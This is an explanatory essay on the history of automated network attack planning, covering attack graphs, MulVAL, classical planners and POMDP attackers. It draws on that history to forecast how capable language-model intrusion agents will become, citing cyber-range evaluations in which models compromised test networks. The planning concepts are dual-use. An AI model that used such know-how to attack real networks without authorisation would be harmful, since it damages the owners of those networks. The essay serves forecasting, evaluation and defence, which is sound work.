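# What earlier automated attack planning research predicts about language model intrusion agents

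## What is automated attack planning, and what could its history predict?

Automated attack planning uses computer programs to work out the steps an intruder could take to break into a computer network. Researchers began building such programs in the late 1990s, mostly for defenders who wanted to know which weaknesses in a large network to fix first. They tried attack graphs, then AI planners, then reinforcement learning, but none of these replaced human penetration testers. Language models have since done the same task with much more success. More than two decades of earlier attempts may help forecasters judge how far that success will go, but only if they are clear about what kind of prediction they want.

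### Hosts, weaknesses and tests

A host is any machine on a network, such as a laptop, a server or a printer. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use. The glossary entry *vulnerability* from the US standards agency NIST collects definitions that cover weak procedures and controls as well as programming errors, so a service left on insecure default settings counts. A glossary from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, NCSC (2018), defines an exploit as software or data that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

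A penetration test, or pentest, is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. A vulnerability scanner checks only whether a weakness might exist, as NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) explains, while a tester exploits the weakness to confirm it. The tester then uses the new access to look around again. Someone playing an outside attacker may start with only a range of network addresses, take over one host visible from the internet, and from there reach hosts that no outsider can contact directly. Moving from one compromised machine to others in the same network is called lateral movement. It can include using legitimate passwords and accounts, according to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour, so an intruder can sometimes cross a network without exploiting any software flaw after the first.

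Pentests are expensive and can cause damage because the testers run real attacks against working systems, so NIST suggested that one a year may be enough. Scans are cheap enough to run all the time, but they produce long lists of separate problems. In 1998, Phillips and Swiler complained in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* that the scanners of the day worked through a "laundry list" and missed linked attacks, in which several modest weaknesses add up to a serious one. Automated attack planning started as an attempt to get some of the insight of a pentest at closer to the price of a scan.

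### A network of three hosts

A toy network of three hosts, called outside, middle and inner, is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Outside stands for the internet, where the attacker begins, and inner holds whatever the attacker wants. Outside connects to middle and middle connects to inner, but outside does not connect directly to inner.

The state is a description of everything that matters at a given moment. Here it is just the set of hosts that the attacker controls, which at the start is {outside}. An action is something the attacker can do to change the state. Each action has preconditions (what must hold first) and effects (what it changes), and an attack step is one action modelled in this way. The toy network has two:

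- Step A requires control of outside and adds control of middle.
- Step B requires control of middle and adds control of inner.

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. The only plan here is A, then B, which takes the state from {outside} to {outside, middle} to {outside, middle, inner}. A program can search for it by trying every action whose preconditions hold, recording the resulting states, and repeating the process from those states until one contains the goal. *Simulated Penetration Testing* (Hoffmann, 2015) describes a commercial planning model with the same structure. Hosts are points on a map, and each attack step moves from a host the attacker controls to a new one. Finding an optimal attack on a single target is equivalent to finding the shortest path across the map.

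Now suppose that A works with probability 0.8 and B, independently, with probability 0.5. The plan then succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and it contains no instruction for the other 60 per cent of cases. A policy covers those cases too, because it gives an action for every situation the attacker might be in. Here, the policy is to try A when the attacker has only outside, try B once the attacker has middle, and give up if either step fails. In a larger network, the policy might switch to another route instead. Hoffmann includes an explicit "give-up" action in his models because a real attacker can always stop.

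The toy network leaves out nearly everything that makes intrusion hard. The attacker has a complete map and a complete list of steps, never loses a host it has taken, and faces no defender. But if B is deleted from the list, a planner will report that no attack on inner exists, even though the real machine may have a weakness that nobody wrote down. Hoffmann warns against reading such a result as proof of safety, because the model is not an exact copy of the network.

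### Three lines of research, and a newcomer

Attack graph research dates from Phillips and Swiler's 1998 paper, written at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. An attack graph shows how attack steps can be combined to reach a goal in a modelled network. The toy network's graph is a single path, but a real network's graph can have many branching paths. Phillips and Swiler credit the basic idea to a colleague, Fred Cohen, and acknowledge that Dacier and colleagues had independently developed a similar "privilege graph".

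AI planning followed in the mid-2000s. A planner is a general-purpose search program that can be applied to problems as different as freight delivery and network intrusion. The user supplies a starting state, a set of actions and a goal, and the program returns a plan. Hoffmann credits a 2005 paper by Boddy and colleagues with bringing attack planning to the planning research community. Core Security, a security company that Hoffmann advised, began using planning commercially in 2010. In 2012, he and two co-authors published a model in which the attacker does not know how the target machines are set up and has to find out.

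Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error to collect reward, arrived in attack planning mainly in the late 2010s. *Autonomous Penetration Testing Using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) is an early example, and *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) cites it among its predecessors. With this approach, no one has to write a search procedure for attacks, but someone still has to build the simulator in which the agent practises and decide which actions it contains.

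These lines of research overlapped in time and borrowed from one another. Hoffmann points out that many attack graphs are mathematically a structure planning researchers already knew by another name, and that security researchers had reinvented the method for building it.

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text. It becomes an agent when surrounding software, called the scaffold, runs it in a loop. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs the command and returns the output as text, and the model uses that output to choose its next step. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes such agents attacking a simulated corporate network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. A single run could use up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, and the scaffold condensed earlier parts of the record so that the model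 could continue.

A language model agent's knowledge of attacks comes largely from training, not from a supplied list of attack steps and their preconditions, and it can issue any command that its tools accept. *AEGIS* (2026) notes that most of these agents discover the network as they attack it, so they usually start without a map. They also carry out the attack, whereas Hoffmann assumed that no one would execute the plans and that their use was to direct a security officer's attention. The contrast with reinforcement learning is slightly less clear, because developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. But the older agents typically learned from scratch inside one simulated world with a fixed set of actions, while a language model brings general knowledge to a network it has never encountered.

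An exhaustive search will always find "A, then B" and can establish that no shorter plan exists in the model. A language model agent gives up both guarantees, and *AEGIS* lists two recurring problems: lost context that leads to repeated actions, and difficulty backtracking after a failed exploit. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) draws the contrast more sharply, describing older systems as "rule-based and human-supervised" and language models as a break from them. That description fits attack graphs better than reinforcement learning agents, which did choose their own actions, though only in a simulator.

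### Finding a flaw is not planning an intrusion

Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software that nobody has recorded. In attack planning, the weaknesses are mostly given, and the task is to work out which to use, in what order and from which machine. In the toy network, discovery would mean learning that Step B exists, while planning would mean recognising that B is useless until A has worked.

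The older research was about planning attacks from known steps. In the commercial model that Hoffmann describes, every action corresponds to a known exploit. Phillips and Swiler hoped that their graphs would reveal new attacks, in the sense of new combinations of known steps.

Evaluators of language models now test the two abilities separately. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports one score for simulated network attacks and another for vulnerability research and exploitation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suite of 95 narrow tasks and a separate set of cyber ranges, which are isolated networks built for exercises and tests. The two kinds of test can give quite different impressions of the same model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4 per cent on the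 expert-level narrow tasks but completed the 32-step corporate network attack in 2 of 10 attempts.

Those figures measure different things, so the gap between them proves little by itself. But long chains are difficult even when each step usually succeeds. An attacker who succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time, and must stop at the first failure, completes 32 steps with probability 0.95³², or about 19 per cent. The attacker can improve those odds by noticing a failure and trying something else, which requires planning.

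Progress in finding flaws does make planning easier, because an agent that can find a new flaw in the middle of an intrusion has more steps to choose from. But the trouble that attack graphs, planners and reinforcement learning agents ran into is evidence about planning, and hardly bears on how good AI will become at finding bugs.

### Three senses of "predict"

The history is most directly useful as a list of seven obstacles that earlier researchers ran into: the computation needed for search, hand-written attack knowledge, incomplete network knowledge, a fixed set of actions, transfer from simulation, absent defenders and missing validation. An obstacle carries over to a new method if it comes from the task rather than from the old method. Incomplete network knowledge comes from the task, because any outsider starts with it, including a human tester. Hand-written attack knowledge came from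 the method. Lippmann and Ingols (2005), in *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs*, cite a study in which an analyst needed between ten minutes and several hours to work out the preconditions and effects of a single attack component. A human tester never compiles such a list, and an agent that learned from text may not need one either. The history therefore predicts that any successor will have to get past the obstacles that come from the task, but not that it will fail, since human intruders regularly get past them.

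A forecaster might also take a base rate from how earlier hopes for the field turned out. In 1998 Phillips and Swiler reported a general consensus among the security experts they had consulted that attack graphs could work well for enterprise-level networks. In the same paper, they said they had not yet generated a graph of realistic size, even from 10 or 20 attack templates. Seven years later Lippmann and Ingols found that no system had analysed a network of more than 20 hosts, although the networks of interest had 10,000 to 100,000. Hoffmann wrote in 2015 that simulated pentesting could become a major application for AI research on sequential decisions. In 2026 *AEGIS* still described the real-world deployment of formal planning as limited, and the transfer of reinforcement learning from simulators to real environments as poor.

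Taken at face value, this record suggests that a promising demonstration in the field is a long way from a working tool. But it is weak evidence on its own, because three lines of research are a small sample and they were not independent. They shared the same way of describing attacks and many of the same simplifications. A forecaster who relied only on this base rate would also have done badly by December 2026, when AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had compromised a test network in every completed run, although no route had been deliberately planted in it.

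That result came from a test, and the history is also useful here because it includes tests that misled people. Early attack graph researchers mostly tried their methods on a handful of hosts, often with data they had entered by hand, and at that size the methods looked workable. Lippmann and Ingols describe one method that took five seconds on a network of four hosts, but hours after the researchers added a fifth host and a few more vulnerabilities. The small test was accurate for its own network but a poor guide to the large ones people cared about, because it left out what made them difficult.

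Modern cyber ranges leave out other things. In a description that predates the Zero Energy range, AISI said that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tooling, and that agents were not penalized for setting off alerts. Omissions like these make attackers look more capable than they would be against a defended network. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than AISI's earlier corporate range, so it is closer to a real network, though by an unknown amount. Tests can also underestimate an agent. An evaluator who stops a run after a million tokens may record a failure for an agent that would have reached the goal with a hundred million.

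## Why could attack graphs not cover a real network?

An attack graph of a company network has to cover thousands of hosts and every way of combining their weaknesses. The first programs for building these graphs could barely handle a few machines. Researchers then found a simplification that removed most of the computation, and by 2006 a desktop computer could build a graph for 1,000 simulated hosts. But when researchers in Sweden compared an attack graph tool's predictions with what human attackers did, they found that the predictions were badly wrong, largely because of the data and rules used in the search.

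### Building a graph from templates

Phillips and Swiler designed a generator with three inputs. Attack templates described generic attack steps and the conditions each one needed. A configuration file described the network, including each machine's operating system, patches, services and links. An attacker profile listed the assumed intruder's skills and equipment.

The generator could work backwards from a goal. It looked for templates whose effects matched the goal, filled in particular users and machines, and added the situations in which those steps would be possible. Then it treated these situations as new goals. In the toy network, control of inner matches the effect of Step B, which requires control of middle. Control of middle matches the effect of Step A, which requires only the attacker's starting position.

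Each link in the graph could carry a probability of success. A route's probability is the product of its links' probabilities, but standard route-finding programs add distances, so Phillips and Swiler proposed using the negative logarithm of each probability as the link's length. The shortest route is then always the most likely one. In the toy network, the two steps have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, which give lengths of 0.223 and 0.693. These add up to 0.916, the length for a probability of 0.4. Phillips and Swiler also wanted to see all the nearly shortest routes, because the probabilities would only be estimates from expert opinion, attack statistics and experiments.

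Each node in this graph described a stage of an attack, including any changes the intruder had made to the network, such as cutting a connection or planting a program. The graph could also become enormous. Phillips and Swiler wrote that creating a node for every possible subset of machines would be impossible "even for small systems", and they had not settled how to group machines to avoid doing so.

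### Twenty hosts, a million states

If each host in a network of 20 is either under an attacker's control or not, the network has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible states. All of them are reachable if the attacker can strike any host from any other. Each state has one outgoing link for every host the attacker has yet to take, which makes 20 × 2¹⁹ = 10,485,760 links in total. Each additional host doubles the number of states, and researchers call this growth state explosion.

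Almost all of this detail is repetition. An attacker who takes host 4 and then host 9 ends up in the same position as one who takes them in the opposite order, but the graph needs separate nodes for holding only host 4, only host 9, and every other partial combination. Firewalls reduce the number of reachable states, but a realistic model also needs several facts per host, such as which accounts the attacker holds and which services are running, and these increase the number again.

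In 2000 Ritchey and Ammann searched for attacks with a model checker, a program engineers use to find faults in circuits and communication protocols. The user supplies a model with a finite number of states and a property that should hold, here that the attacker never reaches a particular goal. If the property fails, the program returns a counterexample, in this case an attack. Lippmann and Ingols report that the demonstration covered four hosts, which Ritchey and Ammann had encoded by hand. Each run produced only one attack, so an administrator who blocked it could not tell how many others remained.

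In 2002, Sheyner and colleagues modified a model checker to return every attack at once. Their program finds all the states the attacker can reach, then keeps those from which the goal is still attainable and the attack steps that connect them. They proved that the resulting graph contains every attack in the model and no irrelevant states. Longstaff and Wing (2004) reprint the paper with its measurements in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*.

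The first test network had two target hosts and the attacker's own machine, with four kinds of attack step. Its state was described in 91 bits, allowing 2⁹¹ possible states, but only 101 were reachable. The tool finished in about five seconds. The researchers then added two hosts, four more kinds of attack step, several vulnerabilities and more flexible firewall settings. The larger model had 229 bits and 6,190 reachable states. Its attack graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 links, and took two hours to build.

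Lippmann and Ingols give the time for this case as two hours in their summary table and three in their text. The original paper reports two hours, of which model checking took only five minutes. The rest went on the researchers' procedure for assembling the graph, which they were still trying to speed up, so the well-known slowness of this example was partly a programming problem. The programming did not cause the growth of the graph, though. Adding two hosts and a few more steps had multiplied the reachable states by about 61.

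Later users of the tool ran into the same growth. Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, tried it on a network of 10 hosts with five vulnerabilities each. The tool took about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million links, too many for any administrator to read. Lippmann and Ingols describe an experiment in which Ortalo and colleagues sometimes could not compute the full graph even for a single Unix computer, which they monitored for 21 months, checking for 13 known vulnerabilities.

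One remedy is to group similar hosts. If the 20 hosts in the example were interchangeable, only the number under the attacker's control would matter, and the 1,048,576 states would shrink to 21. Swiler and colleagues suggested grouping machines on the same local network that had the same configuration and vulnerabilities. Lippmann and Ingols cautioned that the machines would also need the same connections to the rest of the network. Grouping therefore helps most in uniform networks, and the number of states still grows exponentially with the number of groups.

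### An attacker who never loses ground

The largest networks in Lippmann and Ingols's 2005 review had 17 hosts. They judged a method practical for large networks only if the computation it needed grew in proportion to the number of hosts or, at worst, to the square of that number. Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik took the most important step in that direction in 2002 by assuming monotonicity, which means that an attacker never loses access or information once gained.

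Under this assumption, a program can keep one list of everything the attacker has gained instead of tracking alternative states. It goes through the possible attack steps, adds the result of any step whose preconditions are already on the list, and repeats this until a pass adds nothing new. The order of the steps does not matter, because no step removes anything that a later one needs.

The 20-host example has 400 possible steps, if each step goes from one machine to another and the attacker's own computer counts as a starting point. Every pass except the last adds at least one host, so the program needs at most 21 passes and 8,400 checks, instead of a graph with more than a million states.

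The computation required now grows polynomially, as a fixed power of the number of hosts, instead of doubling with each new host, but the size of that power still matters. Ammann and colleagues expected their method to handle tens or hundreds of hosts. Ou and colleagues estimated that its computation grows with at most the sixth power of the number of hosts, which they called a very conservative estimate. At that rate, doubling the number of hosts would multiply the computation by 64.

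Researchers at George Mason University built the method into a tool called Topological Vulnerability Analysis (TVA). Lippmann and Ingols considered it one of the most capable tools of its time, but it had only analysed networks of up to 17 hosts.

Real intrusions often break the assumption. Suppose a new step in the toy network steals a password from middle but crashes the machine, while Step B needs middle to be running. An attacker who takes the password first can no longer use middle to reach inner. A monotonic analysis lists both gains and misses the conflict. Lippmann and Ingols note that it also leaves out attacks meant to disable a service. It cannot represent a defender disconnecting a compromised machine or resetting a stolen password, since both take access away.

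A monotonic analysis ignores the attacker's losses, which makes the attacker look stronger than a real one. It therefore tends to include some attacks that would fail, a tolerable error for someone looking for vulnerabilities. But Ammann's method can also miss attacks, because it needs to know which hosts can contact which before it starts searching. Lippmann and Ingols point out that it misses an intruder who takes over a firewall and opens a new route.

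Researchers disagreed about how much this mattered. *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* describes monotonic methods as unable to represent real-world situations, and proposes a more expressive technique that requires less computation than model checking. Ou and colleagues thought monotonic methods lost little. They argued that almost every attack stems from how a network is configured, so an analyst can describe even a non-monotonic attack by its causes and ignore the details of how it unfolds.

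Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. An administrator who wants to prevent an attack only has to find and remove its causes, but a forecaster estimating how often intrusions succeed needs the details, including the chance that a step backfires or that someone notices it.

### MulVAL and the logical attack graph

Ou and colleagues based their attack graph generator on MulVAL, a program that analyses network security by logical deduction. MulVAL applies if-then rules to the known facts about a network until it can deduce nothing new. Under one rule, for example, an attacker who can run programs on one host can contact a second host if the network permits traffic between them. The generator then turns the record of MulVAL's deductions into a graph.

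In this *logical attack graph*, some nodes stand for single facts rather than the state of the whole network, and others for the deductions that connect those facts. A deduction works only if all the facts it relies on are true, whereas a fact needs just one working deduction. In the toy network, the graph would deduce that the attacker controls inner from three other facts: the attacker controls middle, middle can contact inner, and inner has a weakness. If inner had a second weakness, the graph would gain one more deduction and otherwise stay the same. Ou and colleagues described the older graphs as showing how an attack can happen, and theirs as showing why.

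The most demanding rule in MulVAL involves two hosts at a time, so the size of the graph grows no faster than the square of the number of hosts. Ou and colleagues generated graphs for simulated networks of 1,000 hosts, all connected to one another, on a desktop computer with one gigabyte of memory. The running time grew slightly faster than the square of the number of hosts, and the largest cases almost filled the memory. A network of 1,000 hosts was far larger than one of 17, but it was at the bottom of the range of 1,000 to 10,000 that Ou and colleagues wanted to cover, and well short of the 10,000 to 100,000 that Lippmann and Ingols had in mind.

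The graph stays compact because it does not list attack paths one by one. Listing them brings the explosion back, as Ou and colleagues had found when they tried to print separate paths with an earlier version of MulVAL for a real network of only 20 machines. The experiment with 1,000 machines tested only speed. The researchers had invented the networks and given every machine the same vulnerabilities, so they could not check the graphs against a real network.

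### Where the facts came from

Before a program can deduce anything, someone has to tell it what the network contains and what attackers can do. An analyst might need hours to describe a single attack component, and the resulting list was likely to have gaps. Lippmann and Ingols discuss a TVA example in which the analysis identified removing one file-copying program as a way to stop an attack. An intruder has many other ways to move a file, so an administrator who followed that advice would have wrongly believed the attack was blocked.

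Lippmann and Ingols preferred the worst-case assumption that an attacker who controls any machine can bring in tools and attack from there. This takes far less work than modelling every detail and misses fewer attacks, but the graph will include some attacks that would not succeed.

Reachability, meaning which hosts can contact which, was another problem. Many researchers assumed the user would know it. The TVA researchers estimated it by running a vulnerability scanner from one part of the network to another. But a firewall can have thousands of rules, some of which apply only to particular addresses or times, and a scan from one address exercises only a few of them. Lippmann and Ingols concluded that this approach could severely underestimate reachability. An accurate answer would require the configuration files of every firewall, router and other filtering device. NetSPA, a tool from their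 laboratory at MIT, calculated reachability from firewall rules, but someone had to enter them by hand. Its 17-host example had one firewall with 12 rules.

The model also had to include the defenders. In *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, Sheyner and Wing reduced them to an alarm that sounded when it detected an attack step, and left out regular network activity for simplicity. Their guarantee that the graph missed no attack applied only within the model.

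Any probabilities that researchers calculated from a graph also depended on their inputs. The paper that Longstaff and Wing reprint includes an example in which an intruder has a 0.2 chance of reaching the goal undetected, and an extra monitoring point reduces this to 0.025. The researchers acknowledged that they had chosen the underlying detection rates arbitrarily. The example shows how an administrator could compare two defences, but the accuracy of the comparison would depend on those rates.

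### A test against human attackers

Sommestad and Sandström published *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* in 2015, 17 years after Phillips and Swiler's paper. They knew of no earlier study that had tested an attack graph tool against observed attack attempts. The closest study had used seven servers and checked only whether MulVAL's results changed sensibly when the servers changed.

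Their own test, run on a cyber range in November 2012, covered 199 virtual machines belonging to eight fictitious organisations, some with only a few computers and others with several internal networks separated by firewalls. Scripts imitated office workers who opened every attachment and clicked every link they were sent. Two teams of security specialists, one from the Swedish Defence Research Agency and the other from the Swedish armed forces, had 48 hours to find secret keys hidden in the networks, using only publicly available tools and publicly known exploits.

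Sommestad and Sandström gave MulVAL the results of a commercial vulnerability scanner and details of the networks from the files used to create them. MulVAL then classified each machine by whether an outside attacker could take full control of it. The teams took full control of 40 machines.

| MulVAL's prediction | Attackers took full control | Attackers did not | Share taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 6 | 74 | 8% |
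| Impossible | 34 | 85 | 29% |

The attackers took over machines that MulVAL had classed as safe at more than three times the rate of those it had classed as vulnerable. MulVAL classified 91 of the 199 machines correctly, or 46 per cent. Predicting that no machine would be taken over would have been correct for 159, or 80 per cent.

Attackers compromised all 34 missed machines through vulnerabilities that the scanner had not reported. Yet when Sommestad and Sandström added these vulnerabilities by hand, MulVAL's predictions became correct for only seven of the machines. For the other 27, it now predicted that an attacker could run programs but not gain full control, because it treated every remotely exploitable vulnerability as giving limited access. The vulnerabilities on those 27 machines actually gave full control. Once the researchers corrected this too, MulVAL predicted all 40 successful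 attacks.

They could also have caught all 40 by counting any level of access as a success, but MulVAL would then have classed the vast majority of the surviving machines as vulnerable too. That would have been little help to an administrator deciding what to fix first.

The 34 misses are clear errors, because the attackers did what MulVAL had ruled out. The 74 apparent false alarms are harder to interpret, because a machine that survives for two days may still be vulnerable, and the teams rarely tried the reliable exploits in MulVAL's paths. The 40 successes were not independent, because the teams took over 24 machines through one vulnerability that the scanner had missed. A different mix of machines could therefore have produced quite different percentages.

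Sommestad and Sandström accepted that the scanner was responsible for many of the errors, but they defended the test because researchers had promoted attack graphs as something that could run automatically on a scanner's output. They also expected no significant improvement from the scanner that MulVAL's developers recommended, citing an earlier comparison. The test favored MulVAL in one respect, because it gave MulVAL accurate information about the layout of the networks and the firewall rules, which a real company might not have.

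The test covered one tool in one exercise. Sommestad and Sandström argued that TVA and NetSPA would probably have similar problems because those tools worked on similar principles, but they did not test either. They found no fault with the basic logic of the tools and expected the algorithms to give correct answers if given correct data.

By this stage, the search was no longer the main obstacle. MulVAL had handled all 199 machines, about ten times as many as any system in Lippmann and Ingols's review. But the analysis produced 495,360 attack paths without indicating which ones mattered, and it still missed most of the attacks that worked.

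More computing power would not have found the attacks missing from a graph, because the graph was built from an incomplete vulnerability scan. Sommestad and Sandström cite earlier research in which scanners detected only about half of the vulnerabilities in a network. If a scanner had an independent 50 per cent chance of detecting each flaw, it would detect all the flaws needed for a given three-flaw attack only one time in eight. A planner that searches for attacks without first building a graph would have to work from the same incomplete scan.

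## What did AI planners add, and what did they have to assume?

AI planners let researchers find an attack without first building a graph of every possible attack. By 2010, a planner could work out in 25 seconds how to break into a simulated network of 480 machines. But the researchers had supplied a full description of the network, which a real intruder has to discover. When they planned for an attacker without that description, they could handle only a few machines at a time and needed probabilities that nobody had.

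### An insider in a model office

In classical planning, the planner has a complete description of the starting state, and the outcome of every action is certain. In *Course of Action Generation for Cyber Security Using Classical Planning* (2005), Boddy, Gohde and colleagues applied this method to an employee trying to read a secret document. They described the employee's office in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, so they could use an existing planner, Hoffmann's Metric-FF, instead of writing their own search program.

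The model included people, rooms and keys as well as computers. It had 56 kinds of action, and a typical problem contained 200 to 300 facts, such as which room someone was in or whose instructions a colleague trusted. A user could ask for the plan with the lowest risk of detection or set a limit on that risk.

Metric-FF builds a plan forwards from the starting state. To choose the next action, it estimates the remaining distance to the goal by solving an easier problem in which actions never undo anything. Attack graph research makes the same assumption, called monotonicity, but Metric-FF uses it only to guide the search. The planner still applies each action's real effects, so a bad estimate can waste time but cannot produce an invalid plan.

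The test scenario had four computers and a firewall between two parts of the network. Boddy and colleagues ran the planner, changed a line or two of the model to block the attack it found, and ran the planner again. They had to block seven attacks before no plan remained. When they made the system administrator a second malicious insider, the planner found two more. The nine plans had between 18 and 44 steps, and the planner found each in under five seconds. It combined technical steps with physical and social ones. One plan involved reading a colleague's screen over his shoulder, and several relied on deceptive emails.

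Boddy and colleagues contrasted these times with the two hours that Sheyner and colleagues had needed to build an attack graph for a similarly small network. However, they had not run the two methods on the same problem, and a planner can stop at the first attack it finds, while Sheyner's program returned all of them. Getting every attack out of a planner is much harder, because once it has found one plan, it can produce a great many slightly longer ones by inserting irrelevant steps.

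The planner's speed also depended on how carefully people wrote the model. Metric-FF expands each general action into a separate version for every combination of people, machines and programs that could be involved. One action had nine blanks to fill in. With three options for each, that makes 3⁹ = 19,683 versions. Boddy and colleagues split it into two consecutive actions with five and six blanks, which together have 3⁵ + 3⁶ = 972 versions. They called choosing such splits "more a matter of art than algorithm" and had to do it by hand.

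Extending the model was difficult too, because adding an action could mean revising existing ones. For example, a modeller who adds a step in which the attacker recovers a secret left on a disk must also mark every existing action that might leave a secret there. Very detailed models took a lot of work to build, and even a minor change to the network meant extensive revision. Experts who reviewed the office model thought its level of detail was about right, but estimated that a realistic version would need to be about ten times larger. Boddy and colleagues believed this was feasible but had not done it.

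### From a tool's catalogue to a plan

Core Security could more easily build a large model because it already sold a pentesting tool with a catalogue of exploits. Its researchers began work on attack planning in 2003 with a conceptual model of assets, actions and goals. The attacker in that model started with incomplete knowledge and gathered information during the attack. *Attack Planning in the Real World* (Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte, 2010) translated the model into PDDL but left out the information gathering.

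Their program did most of the translation automatically. The pentesting tool already recorded what each exploit needed, such as a particular operating system and a service the attacker could contact, and the program turned these requirements into the preconditions of a planning action. The action's effect was control of the target machine, and its running time was set to the exploit's average in the company's own tests. The program used the tool's records of the target network as the starting state. The planner then looked for a sequence of actions with a short total running time, and the pentesting tool carried it out.

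An exploit that worked on several operating systems became a separate action for each one. The tool had about 700 exploits, almost 300 of them remote, and these became about 1,800 planning actions. No one had to write those actions for the planner, although Core Security's staff had to keep the exploit catalogue up to date. For a company that already maintained such a catalogue, the need for hand-written attack knowledge was a much smaller obstacle than it had been for attack graph researchers.

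Lucangeli Obes and colleagues tested the planner on simulated networks with four types of machine. Planning an attack in a network of 480 machines took 25 seconds and less than four gigabytes of memory. Doubling the number of actions from 720 to 1,440 made two planners 2.2 and 2.6 times slower. Planning how to take over half the machines in a network of 200 took less than six seconds.

They also lengthened the chain of machines between the attacker and the target. With 20 machines to pass through, the plans had more than 60 steps, but the planner needed no more memory than for short chains. Many of these steps were bookkeeping, though. One of their plans has 19 steps but only five exploits, because recording that two machines can communicate, or that the attacker now controls one, counts as a separate step. A 60-step plan of this kind is therefore not twice as demanding as the 32-step corporate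 network attack that AISI uses to test language models.

The researchers went further than drawing a graph and ran the plans through the pentesting tool against a set of test scenarios. They reported how quickly the planner worked, but not how often its plans succeeded. They also assumed that the tool already had the necessary information about the network, including which machines could contact which others. They wrote that how to deal with incomplete knowledge was an important question for future work.

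### Five assumptions and a shortest path

In his 2015 survey, Hoffmann listed the assumptions behind the commercial planning model. In plain words, they are:

| Assumption | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| The attacker has a complete map of the network | Exploring an unfamiliar network |
| The attacker knows how every machine is configured | Scanning, guessing and being wrong |
| The attack changes neither the map nor any machine's configuration | Altering a machine to make a later step possible |
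| The attacker never loses anything gained | Crashed machines and reset passwords |
| Every step leads from a controlled machine to a new one | Collecting passwords for later use |

Together, these assumptions make the problem very simple when there is only one target machine. Because configurations never change, a program can check them all at the start and discard every action that would not work. Each remaining action requires only control of the machine it starts from, and its only effect is control of the machine it reaches. The action can therefore be treated as a road between the two machines, with its running time as the length, and the best attack is the shortest route to the target.

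The planner handled 480 machines, far more than the early attack graph programs could, but it was solving a much easier problem than a real intruder faces. Hoffmann asked why Core Security needed a planner at all, and his reasons were mostly practical. An off-the-shelf planner was easy to adopt, could handle several targets, and would still work if the company later made the model more complicated. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues had pointed out that their planner could represent attackers losing what they had gained, but in the simplified version Hoffmann analysed, actions only add to what the attacker has.

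Hoffmann thought some of the five assumptions were more harmful than others. He considered it fairly safe to assume that the attack changes nothing about the machines, because intruders seldom need to change them, and a modeller can cover many of the exceptions by treating different levels of access to one machine as different machines. The assumption about configurations, however, was unrealistic even for Core Security's own customers, whose employees could install or update software without telling anyone. The company's tool therefore scanned the network first, chose the most plausible configuration for each machine, and gave the planner that guess as fact.

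None of these models includes a defender. Hoffmann explained that he wanted to deal with simpler things first. He also doubted that a single intrusion was really a game between two sides, since it is more or less over once the defender notices. That doubt is reasonable if defenders always remove an intruder they notice, but it is less convincing for a large network, where a defender may see one suspicious event and miss the rest.

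### Planning with beliefs

To find out what the commercial planner left out, Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann modelled an attacker who knows the map of the network but is unsure how its machines are configured. They introduced the idea in *Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?* (2011) and developed it in *POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (2012).

A Markov decision process (MDP) models decisions in which actions have uncertain outcomes but the decision-maker always knows the current state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the decision-maker also has to infer the state from observations. The attacker therefore keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state.

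Suppose an attacker believes a machine has one of eight configurations, each with probability 1/8, and an exploit works on exactly one of them. If the exploit fails, the attacker can rule out that configuration, and the probability of each of the other seven rises to 1/7 (1/8 divided by the remaining 7/8). If the attacker had first scanned the machine and ruled out four of the configurations on which the exploit fails, the exploit's chance of success would have been 1/4 instead of 1/8.

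This lets a planner weigh the benefit of a scan against the time it takes. The commercial tool scanned everything before it started planning, but a POMDP policy can scan only when the result might change the attacker's next action. It can also use a failed exploit to update the odds that another will work. In one of the researchers' examples, the attacker earns 100 points for taking over a machine and loses 10 for each action. The attacker has two exploits for different programs, but a single protection mechanism blocks both. When the second exploit has about a 20 per cent chance of working, trying it has an expected value of 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 points. If the first exploit has already failed, the protection is probably switched on, and the second exploit's chance falls to about 5 per cent. The expected value is then 0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5 points, so the best policy is to give up on that machine.

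This is difficult because the number of states multiplies with each machine. The example with two exploits needs 19 states to describe one machine, so four such machines would need 19⁴ = 130,321. Solving the problem is harder still, because the solver has to choose actions for beliefs as well as states, and there are infinitely many ways to spread probability over even two states.

The researchers solved very simple cases with up to seven machines, each with only three states. With eight machines, there were 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations of these states, plus one state for ending the attack, and the solver ran out of memory while reading the file. Hoffmann later wrote that models of more than one host had been infeasible, which was true for realistic machines.

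They worked around this by solving a POMDP for one machine at a time and combining the answers. The method first divides the network into parts that an attacker can enter by only one route. It then looks for the best paths within each part, chooses which machine to attack first in each group along a path, and solves the POMDP for that machine. It works backwards from the far end of the network, so that the value of a machine includes the value of whatever the attacker can reach from it.

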